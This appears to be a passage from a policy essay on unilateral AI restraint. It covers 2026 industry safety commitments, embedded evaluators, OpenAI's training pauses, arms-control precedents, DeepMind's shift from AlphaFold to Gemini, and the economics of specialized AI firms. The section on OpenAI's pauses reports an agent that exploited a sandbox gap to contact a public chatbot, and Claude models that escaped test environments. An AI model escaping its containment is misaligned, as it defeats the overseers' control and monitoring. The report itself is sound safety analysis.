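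On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

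Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announces that a team from METR has started work and will publish its results. The company cites both its own pledge and the Accord. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level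 access Altman had promised. He also points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

The order of events suggests that OpenAI followed Anthropic rather than the government, since Altman made his pledge 17 days before the Accord and in direct reply to Amodei. But OpenAI may have followed neither, because the companies also had a shared reason to act. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Pressure to slow down had also been building since the summer, and by late July OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement (Fortune, 2026).

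They also had a political reason. Berkowitz notes that members of Congress were demanding action less than two months before the midterm elections, and suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it disliked. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise treat their statements as an attempt at regulatory capture.

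Most plausibly, the incident and the politics made companies willing to act, and Amodei's essay gave them a specific measure to take. Anthropic's example probably explains why Altman promised that measure so quickly. It had less influence on what OpenAI delivered, which resembled the looser Accord more than the original pledge.

The measure was also easy to copy, because evaluators do not stop a company from building anything. OpenAI set a more demanding example the same day, when Altman announced that it would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market debut in November.

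### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, the first time after the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause. OpenAI gave the details on 18 August. Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks, and Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety.

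OpenAI's second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models, but the company kept selling ChatGPT throughout. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again") attributes the pause to an agent that was supposed to be looking up information. The agent exploited a gap in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company abandoned that training run and planned a new one with stronger measures against such behaviour, although the old run had already penalized escapes.

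No competitor is known to have stopped training because OpenAI had. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and suspended non-essential training. But according to 北京商报, it did so to correct its own failures, after a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs found three cases in which Claude models had escaped from test environments. Competitors also had little time to join the second pause, which OpenAI announced on 25 September and ended six days later.

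The pauses were poor signals of restraint because OpenAI needed to repair its containment before it could safely continue, and a company with no intention of slowing down would have needed to do the same. In BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) ("OpenAI announced a pause in the AI race, but experts did not believe it"), Russian experts doubt that OpenAI would give its competitors time and suspect a publicity motive.

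Governments did not treat the pauses as an example either. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", though he had agreed with Xi Jinping that week to share information about AI dangers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying earlier that month that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Berkowitz saw no comparable change of mind in China. Amodei does not seem to have expected one, since he writes that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead.

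### Competition for staff

Amodei argues more broadly that good practices spread through a "race to the top". His main example is recruitment, where rivals become more interested in a practice once they learn that they lost candidates by not adopting it. In his November essay, he adds that he asks new recruits to pass on their reasons, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

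The mechanism is believable, because a few hundred researchers can matter a great deal to these companies. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and it shows interest rather than adoption. His best example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies all followed within a few months. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, but Google DeepMind took until May 2024. Several others published theirs only after 16 companies had promised the British and South Korean governments, also in May 2024, that they would. Here too, companies had both an example and a government request to follow. Anthropic has since dropped its general promise to pause, which was the most demanding part of its framework.

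Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He is especially doubtful about evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the law requires it. Karpf expects voluntary evaluators either to take salaries from the company they judge or to earn so much less than its staff that they eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

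AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Companies can ignore these conditions, though. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state bills that would have required outside audits. A company that copies a practice voluntarily but opposes a law requiring it probably wants to be able to stop.

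Competition for staff would do much less to spread a specialized-only policy. Researchers can ask OpenAI for better evaluators and still build general models there. OpenAI would have no reason to compete for researchers who refused to build general models at all. With Anthropic out of general AI, OpenAI would also have one fewer competitor for everyone else.

### Four earlier examples of unilateral restraint

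The United States has several times given up a weapon or technology and hoped others would do likewise. The table compares four cases.

| American step | Cost to the United States | What others could check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renounces biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Destruction of weapons, but not the absence of secret research | The Soviet Union signs a treaty in 1972 and expands its programme in secret |
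| Halts commercial plutonium reprocessing, 1977 | Moderate, mostly to industry | Almost everything, since the plants are large | Britain, France and Japan continue |
| Withdraws most short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low, as the Cold War was ending | Some withdrawals, with no formal inspections | The Soviet Union announces similar cuts eight days later |
| Stops destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, 2022 | Very low, as it keeps the missiles | Nearly everything, because tests leave debris in orbit | Dozens of countries make the same pledge, but not Russia or China |

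President Nixon gave up biological weapons when the United States already had nuclear ones and many officials doubted that germs would be useful in battle. His decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979, an anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people and nearly exposed the programme. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had thought the Americans were hiding one too. The United States had kept its defensive research, which can look much like weapons research from outside. The suspicion may also have been a convenient excuse, since Soviet leaders stood to gain a weapon that their main rival no longer had.

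Countries may decline to follow a unilateral example even when they believe the restraint is real. In 1977, three years after India tested a nuclear device, President Carter halted the reprocessing of used reactor fuel in the United States, partly to discourage other countries from doing it. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into bombs. Nobody doubted that American companies had stopped, but Britain approved a large new plant in 1978, France expanded its own, and Japan started up its first, because all three expected plutonium to make them less dependent on imported fuel. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, a clear case of type shift, but American companies found reprocessing too expensive to resume.

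In 1991 the Soviet Union responded in kind to a unilateral American arms cut. President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide and remove tactical ones from its ships, and he asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on 5 October. Both governments had strong reasons of their own for the cuts. The weapons had lost much of their purpose, and after the failed coup in Moscow that August both feared losing control of the Soviet ones. Neither side set up inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

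In 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and that December 155 countries supported a United Nations resolution against them. Most of the countries that followed the American example had nothing to give up, because only the United States, Russia, China and India had ever carried out such tests. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

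Four prominent cases, all involving the United States, can't establish a rule, but they are evidence against the idea that rivals will follow a country's restraint as long as they believe it is real. Rivals followed when they already wanted to stop, and countries without the technology followed when doing so required no sacrifice. American restraint also helped create norms and treaties, which may be worth having even if the main rival cheats or stays out.

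General AI resembles plutonium reprocessing in that rivals expect large economic benefits from it, and biological weapons in that outsiders can see the buildings without knowing what happens inside. Both similarities make rivals less likely to follow an American example. The expected benefits are also far larger than for any of the four technologies, and China has so far shown no wish to give them up. If Chinese and American leaders came to fear losing control of AI as much as leaders feared stray nuclear weapons in 1991, an American step might well bring a quick reply. But Bush offered a limited cut, asked for a matching one and still had thousands of weapons left to bargain with. A state that had already given up general AI would have much less to offer in a second round.

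## How Google DeepMind moved from specialized systems to Gemini

DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns, became famous for specialized systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google made general models the laboratory's main project, and by the summer of 2026 the AlphaFold team no longer existed.

DeepMind started in 2010 "as a research lab to build AGI", with games as a proving ground, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, the Nobel lecture by its co-founder Demis Hassabis (2024). It had no policy of building only specialized systems, so its history can't show what happens to a company that gives up general AI. It is better evidence of how competition affects a laboratory that does outstanding specialized work and whose head would have liked to go slowly.

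### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment could take months or years, but AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence, usually within minutes or hours. DeepMind trained the system on known sequences and on structures that laboratories had already determined. In 2020 the second version dominated CASP, a blind test that compares predictions with unreleased experimental structures, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

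DeepMind first planned to let scientists request one protein at a time. In a 2026 interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, which Versolexis transcribed, Hassabis recalls realizing during a meeting that this was unnecessary. Scientists knew of about 200 million proteins, and AlphaFold might need 10 seconds for each. One machine would therefore take about 63 years, and 63 machines could finish in a year. DeepMind put the predictions in a free database, which it launched in 2021 with EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute.

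Hassabis told Abram that more than three million researchers now use AlphaFold. Some combined its predictions with experimental data to work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, a huge ring that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. Medicine is taking longer, but Hassabis said that some drugs developed with AlphaFold's help had reached clinical trials, and he hoped to see dozens within a few years.

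In October 2024 Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The other half went to David Baker (Fortune, 2024), who pioneered the design of entirely new proteins. By then Hassabis had been in charge of Google's general AI systems for 18 months.

### ChatGPT and the merger with Google Brain

Google already had the technology behind ChatGPT. Its researchers had invented the transformer, DeepMind had trained large language models, and in May 2021 Google had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA. In *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution,’* (Crouse, 2025), Hassabis says that leading laboratories had similar systems but held them back because of faults such as hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. Hassabis thinks nobody, including OpenAI, fully understood how much people would value such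 a flawed product.

Google's management declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT's release, as Grant and Metz reported in *The New York Times* the following month. The company feared for its search business. Google's caution had not kept chatbots off the market, and it had given OpenAI the chance to be first. This is a small example of replacement, but Google's stated reason for waiting was that the product was unreliable, not that it might cause a catastrophe.

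In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI research group. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff that building more capable and general AI would require "greater speed". In a companion note, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put Hassabis in charge of the company's most capable general systems and announced a series of powerful multimodal models (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*). These models, which can handle images and sound as well as text, became Gemini.

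The merger happened partly because even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects, as Hassabis later explained (Fortune, 2026). Google also moved many people, and Victor's *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI* describes hundreds of them scrambling to release Gemini that autumn. There were also signs of the safety corner-cutting that race models predict. Fortune (2023) cites a Bloomberg report that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up. Those are ordinary product harms, though, and one news report can't establish that Google also became more careless about catastrophic ones.

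DeepMind continued to build specialized systems. In 2024 it released AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs. AlphaGenome, released shortly before Hassabis spoke to Abram, predicts whether a change at a single position in a person's DNA is likely to be harmful. But Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, notes that DeepMind, which had worked for years without pressure to contribute to Google's profits, was now central to the company's main products.

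### The events of 2026

For a while the strategy looked like a success. Gemini did so well in late 2025 that Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). But Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook Google again. Cai (2026, *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*) reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin addressed hundreds of employees in April and urged DeepMind to move faster. Google then missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Engineers who spoke to Nolan (2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*) blamed Google's failure to prioritize coding enough.

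Early in the year Google enlisted two of the AlphaFold researchers, Jumper and Jonas Adler, for "Code Strike", an internal team trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. In June Jumper announced he was leaving for Anthropic, a day after Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, announced a move to OpenAI. Neither Jumper nor Anthropic disclosed what he would do there, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Anthropic had been expanding in biology and had paid $400 million in stock for a small biotechnology company in April. Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, also left for Anthropic.

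On 29 July, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had disbanded the AlphaFold team (the date is from PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*). According to The Decoder's summary, *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, Google had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors over the past year. Some went to projects based on Gemini, and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic Labs, Google's sister company for drug discovery. Nearly a quarter of the authors who had worked full-time at DeepMind had left the company.

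DeepMind confirmed the moves, but a spokesperson told Scientific American that many had happened more than a year earlier. The team seems to have shrunk gradually, and the public learned of it from the July report.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, told the *Financial Times* that for nine years the lab had focused on grand challenges and given every project one concrete goal. "The strategy has evolved," he said. DeepMind was now also building Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. The Decoder's description of the old approach as abandoned is probably too strong, since some of the reassigned researchers went to other scientific problems.

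On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over the laboratory as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, and nobody took the title of chief executive. In Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai told staff that Google had to "stay focused on the AI frontier". In a message that appears in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu gave priority to the Gemini roadmap "as we progress toward AGI".

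Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to influence how AGI turned out and to speed up work on curing diseases. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the reorganization moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied this and said the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. Hassabis, the person most closely associated with DeepMind's specialized systems, no longer ran the laboratory from day to day. Gemini 4 later put Google level with OpenAI in Artificial Analysis's ranking, but Google had begun training the model before the reorganization.

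### Why DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team

The simplest explanation is that the team had finished its task. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction, and told Scientific American that DeepMind's decision to move on was not surprising. DeepMind had picked the problem because it offered a clear test of success. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group did some of the groundwork for AlphaFold, said she would have done the same.

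The breakup also did little harm to science. The database is still available, and DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3's code and let academics use its trained parameters. Other groups have since built their own versions and extensions, so Moult doubts that the field will slow down. Outsiders had, in effect, already replaced DeepMind. The prospect of being replaced is usually an argument against giving up general AI, but here it made it easier for DeepMind to leave a specialized field.

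Moult's "largely solved" applies only to the task that CASP measured. Many proteins switch between shapes or work as parts of larger complexes, and researchers still struggle to predict those changes and what will bind to a protein. DeepMind could have made these problems its next grand challenge and kept the team together. Completing the CASP task explains why the original project ended, but it doesn't explain why a Nobel laureate in chemistry spent part of 2026 trying to improve Google's coding tools.

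Competition is a good explanation for Google's shift toward Gemini and Code Strike. Google created Code Strike to catch up with two rivals, and it had given priority to Gemini ever since ChatGPT alarmed it. Competition is a poorer explanation for why some researchers went to fusion, enzyme design or genomics. If many of the researchers' moves happened before the summer of 2025, the coding crisis of 2026 can't have caused them, although the earlier effort to catch up with OpenAI might have.

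General models had also become more useful to scientists. A Gemini-based assistant could read papers, write code and plan experiments in many fields, whereas AlphaFold only predicts molecular structures. This is a good reason to put new effort into Gemini, but it doesn't make AlphaFold obsolete, since an assistant could run AlphaFold when a task required a structure. Neither Moult nor Marks says that general models have overtaken AlphaFold as they overtook AlphaProof in mathematics.

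This explanation is hard to separate from competitive pressure. Anthropic launched Claude Science, a product for biology and drug discovery, in 2026, so Google had a commercial reason to offer scientists a general assistant even if DeepMind would have wanted one anyway.

Money was probably a factor too. Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. According to Fortune, Hassabis has argued that Google needs commercial success to keep offering such resources free. On that view, the general products pay for the specialized science, and a laboratory that gave them up would need another source of funds.

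The most likely account is that AlphaFold's success made the team dispensable and competition then influenced where its members went. The best way to test this would be to count how many authors moved to Gemini and when. If most went there before 2025, that would suggest competition played a larger part in the breakup. If most went to other scientific problems, the breakup would look more like the normal end of a successful project.

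Google employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals offered them more money, because they were frustrated at being behind, and because they hoped to get rich when Anthropic and OpenAI went public. A laboratory that renounced general AI would have even more trouble keeping people like these. But for some researchers, the pressure to make money was a reason to leave. Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, left in August to start a company for discoveries in science, engineering and machine learning. He told *The New York Times* that outside Google he might make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interests.

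### What Hassabis would have preferred

In a 2025 interview with *The Guardian*, Hassabis said that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and he would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". When Abram read this remark back to him in 2026, he described the alternative in more detail. The best scientists would have worked on AGI together, in an effort like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and made sure they understood each step before taking the next. Reaching AGI this way might have taken one or two decades longer. In the meantime, they would have built many specialized systems like AlphaFold, so that people could have new medicines, materials and sources of energy without waiting for AGI.

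Hassabis had already expressed this preference a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, when he told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". In October 2024, soon after the Nobel announcement, he told Axios (2024) that he would rather AI had "stayed more of a scientific level", but that it had become too popular for that.

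His plan depends on the leading scientists going slowly together and ends with AGI, so it is quite different from unilateral restraint. He never proposed that DeepMind stop while others continued. He told Abram that everyone was now "locked into" a ferocious commercial race, that the rivalry between the United States and China added to it, and that a pragmatic engineer has to deal with the world as it is.

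Hassabis also sees advantages in how things turned out. Progress has been faster, and the public can try systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, which gives society time to adjust. Millions of users also find faults that a company's own testers miss. This last point is a real objection to keeping AI in the laboratory, since a developer that did so might know less about how its systems fail. Hassabis is more ambivalent about speed, and told Albergotti that commercial pressure had made companies share less of their research and that slower progress "may be a good thing".

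DeepMind's history is strong evidence that a leader's preference is not enough to keep a laboratory on specialized AI. Hassabis wanted more time, had the most admired specialized system in the world and worked for one of its richest companies, yet he ended up directing a hurried effort to build general models. He also could not decide alone, because Google owned the laboratory and believed that ChatGPT threatened its main business. A laboratory inside a larger company would need its owners, as well as its head, to commit to restraint.

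DeepMind's move to Gemini is much weaker evidence of what a company would do if its owners had committed to specialized AI. Hassabis could join the race without giving up his original goal, but such a company would have to reverse its whole policy. Unlike Google, it might also have no search business to defend. The move shows how easily a laboratory can set aside caution it never formally adopted, but breaking a binding rule would be harder.

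Google's choice may also have affected its rivals. OpenAI declared its code red in December 2025 because Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT. If Google had kept DeepMind on specialized systems, OpenAI would have had one less reason to hurry that winter. The effect might not have lasted long, because by April Anthropic's progress was alarming Google and would presumably have put pressure on OpenAI too.

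## Whether firms committed to specialized AI can survive

A laboratory whose owners committed to specialized AI would still have to make money while other companies sold general models that could do some of the same work. This is easier for a firm that sells something a general model can't supply by itself, such as a tested drug or a taxi ride. A firm that sells text is in a weaker position, because its customers can get text from Claude or ChatGPT.

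### How a general model takes a specialist's market

A general developer spreads the cost of its model over thousands of uses, while a specialist has to recover its costs from one market. Let F be what a specialist spends each year to keep its model up to date, c its running cost per task, p the price of the same task on a general model, and q the extra amount customers will pay for the specialist's better quality. With N tasks a year, the specialist breaks even if

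N(p + q − c) = F

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the specialist's fixed cost F is $20 million a year, its cost per task c is 1 cent, and the general model's price per task p is 10 cents. If the two models are equal in quality, the specialist needs about 222 million tasks a year to break even. If the general model's price falls to 3 cents, it needs a billion. If customers would pay 5 cents more per task for the specialist's better quality, it would need only about 286 million at that lower price, but only until the general model caught up in quality.

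A specialized firm has to fund every improvement to its model itself, while general models can also improve at the same task without anybody working on it. For example, a developer might train a larger model to write better software and find that it also translates contracts better.

Many customers also prefer to deal with one supplier. A company that already uses a general assistant has negotiated the contract, checked the security and trained its staff. A separate tool has to be good enough to justify doing all that again.

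In March 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters trained on about 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion of general text. Training took about 1.3 million hours of chip time, and the model did better on financial tasks than open models of similar size. But OpenAI had released GPT-4, a general-purpose model, two weeks earlier. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan found that GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on most of the financial tests they compared. On linked questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76 percent right, against 43 percent for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and organizations.

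Bloomberg was unharmed because it sells data and terminals rather than access to a model. A firm whose only product was BloombergGPT would have been in serious trouble within months.

### What protects a specialist

BloombergGPT also shows that private data offer less protection than one might think. Bloomberg had an archive that nobody else could match, but a larger model could do most of the tasks without it. Data protect a specialist best when they record something that general models can't learn from public text, such as how thousands of patients responded to a treatment. Even then, the owner may license the data to a developer of general models.

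Physical testing is harder to get around. A general model can propose a new molecule, but somebody still has to make it and test it in cells, animals and people. A firm with its own laboratory also learns from failed experiments that it never publishes.

Regulators usually approve a particular product for a particular use, which suits a system that does one job and seldom changes. Developers of general models replace them every few months, and a new version might need new evidence for approval. Liability can also favor specialized firms, because a hospital wants a supplier that will answer for mistakes, and a general developer may be reluctant to do so for uses it has never tested. Neither barrier is permanent, since a general developer can seek approval and buy insurance if the market is large enough.

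Low running costs are a specialist's most widely available protection. Microsoft sells both specialized and general models, and Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that its cybersecurity model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one test at less than 2 percent of the cost per task. Its coding model, MAI Code 2, reaches 98 percent of the quality of GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price. These gaps matter to a customer that runs agents all day, but they can close quickly because general developers also sell small, cheap models and can cut prices.

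### Drug discovery and self-driving cars

Isomorphic Labs has most of these protections. According to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026), the company spun out of Google DeepMind in 2021 to commercialize AlphaFold. It trains its own drug-design models. In May 2026 it raised $2.1 billion from investors including the venture firm Thrive Capital, Alphabet, and state funds from Abu Dhabi, Singapore and Britain. European Biotechnology Magazine's *Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1B for AI-enabled drug discovery drive* reports that it had already raised $600 million and partnered with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson.

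Investors clearly believe in Isomorphic Labs, but its sales do not yet support it. Lilly and Novartis together paid $82.5 million upfront for their first agreements in 2024, about 3 percent of the $2.7 billion that Isomorphic has raised. The two agreements could bring in nearly $3 billion more if the drugs succeed. According to Rallies' *Isomorphic Labs’ $2.1B Series B Boosts AI Drug Pipeline Toward 2026 Trials*, the company aims to get drug candidates into clinical trials by the end of 2026. About nine in ten candidates that enter trials never reach the market.

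Isomorphic's best protection is that its final product is a drug. Isomorphic Labs (2026) says its new funding is meant to speed up its move from "pioneering novel AI models to applying them at scale". If Anthropic or anyone else built a general model that designed molecules better, Isomorphic could pay to use it and still own the patents on its drugs. That would save the company, but it would depend on somebody else's general AI.

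Waymo also sells a physical service. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, when it was providing about 400,000 rides a week. A developer of general AI would need cars, sensors, depots and permits to compete with it, and Waymo's good safety record helps it get permits. These requirements can also ruin a specialist. General Motors stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi company, in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion, about a year after California suspended Cruise's driverless permits over an accident. Waymo also uses some general AI, having built a driving simulator on Genie 3, DeepMind's general model of how scenes change over time.

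Neither company is a good test of whether a firm that builds only specialized AI can survive on its own. Alphabet supports both with profits from its search business, and it also owns Gemini, so the group as a whole is not restricted to specialized AI.

### Translation

DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, is a better test because it has no such parent. It trains its own translation models and has competed with Google Translate since 2017. Specialists in translation have little protection from competitors, because example translations are plentiful on the internet, most uses need no approval, and a customer can compare two translations in a minute. Coinlive lists ChatGPT among the competitors DeepL has faced in recent years.

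DeepL's sales still grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared. Revenue rose from €55.1 million in 2022 to €156 million in 2024, or about 68 percent a year, according to financial filings cited by Particle News. But the company lost €75 million in 2024, equal to nearly half its revenue. Investors had valued it at $2 billion that May, and Slator's *DeepL IPO 2026* reports that it later hoped to go public at a valuation of up to $5 billion.

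In 2026 DeepL announced that it would lay off 250 of its more than 1,000 employees. In Techzine's *DeepL is laying off a quarter of its workforce*, DeepL's founder and chief executive, Jarek Kutylowski, describes the cuts as a deliberate change of structure rather than an emergency measure, saying that "the right time to make a move like this is before you have to". The cuts could therefore reflect DeepL's own use of AI rather than lost customers, and they don't prove that general models have beaten it.

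DeepL's new products are stronger evidence of the pressure to expand beyond specialized AI. In 2025 it introduced an agent for finance, sales and customer service, which the company says can automate "a wide range of knowledge work tasks" (heise online's *Cologne AI translator DeepL lays off a quarter of its workforce*). In April 2026 it presented real-time speech translation, which is still specialized, and a platform that goes "beyond simple translation" (DeepL 2026). A firm with a large loss and ambitious investors has good reasons to enter bigger markets. DeepL had never promised to stay out of them, but a firm that had made that promise would feel the same pressure.

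### Law and the software sell-off

Many companies that look specialized sell products built on general models. Harvey, an American company that makes AI for lawyers, started with OpenAI's models and worked with OpenAI to train one of them further on case law. In May 2025 it added models from Anthropic and Google. It explained that seven general models now outperformed the original Harvey system on Harvey's own legal test, less than a year after it had published that system's results. Although general models had overtaken its specialized system, Harvey adopted them, and investors valued it at $8 billion that December.

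Harvey's success shows the value of knowing a profession and its customers, but it is not evidence about whether a firm can give up general AI and stay in business. Harvey pays the companies that build general AI and would have little to sell if they stopped. Only firms that train their own specialized models, such as DeepL and Isomorphic, can provide that evidence.

The distinction matters for interpreting the fall in software shares in early 2026. On 30 January Anthropic released extensions for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, including one that reviews contracts. Investors saw that a general agent could do work that companies were buying separate programs to do. On 3 February Thomson Reuters and RELX, which own the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, each lost more than a tenth of their market value. Two days later Fortune estimated that software shares as a whole had lost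 $1 trillion.

OpenAI announced its own agent platform, Frontier, on the day of that report. Frontier was meant to work with business programs such as Salesforce and Workday, and Fortune asked whether it might eventually replace them. Both outcomes are plausible, because an agent that handles a company's sales still needs somewhere to store records, but the company may not need to pay for as many user accounts.

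The sell-off shows that investors changed their forecasts, not that customers had already left. It is also weak evidence about specialized AI, because most of the companies affected sold databases or ordinary software. Thomson Reuters uses general models in its own legal assistant, but it also has Westlaw's content, which Anthropic lacks and the courts may help to protect. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware ruled that Ross Intelligence, a small competitor, had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using Westlaw's material to train a legal search tool. Ross was a specialized AI company, and its need for private data led to its loss in court.

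### Microsoft's programme

Among the largest technology companies, Microsoft came closest to giving up general AI, but it did so under a contract. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that its agreement with OpenAI barred it from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in March 2024 to lead its consumer AI business, called this "a big limitation". TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban on using OpenAI's research to build AGI.

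Microsoft's contract with OpenAI did not confine it to specialized AI. Microsoft could sell OpenAI's general models and train smaller ones of its own. In August 2025, while the contract's restriction still applied, it released the general text model MAI-1-preview.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement that allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners (OpenAI, 2025). If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it would still face a limit on computation, but one far above what leading models then required. Nine days later, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team.

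In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) writes that his team will build systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. He argues that a series of focused systems would be easier to contain and align than one unlimited system, and could still provide almost all the benefits of AI. He also sees a collective action problem, because developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster.

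His examples don't fit the description very well. One is an AI companion that would help everyone learn, work and cope with life, which is a very general purpose. Another is MAI-DxO, a medical system that solved 85 percent of a set of very hard diagnostic cases, while doctors working without colleagues or reference books solved about 20 percent. More importantly, MAI-DxO coordinated general models rather than being a specialized model itself, and it did best with OpenAI's o3.

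Suleyman was also open about his larger ambitions. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* quotes him as saying that future gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve themselves, and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". He expected his team to need a year or two to produce frontier models. The table lists the main models that followed and the earlier one from August 2025.

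| Date | Model | Kind | Details |
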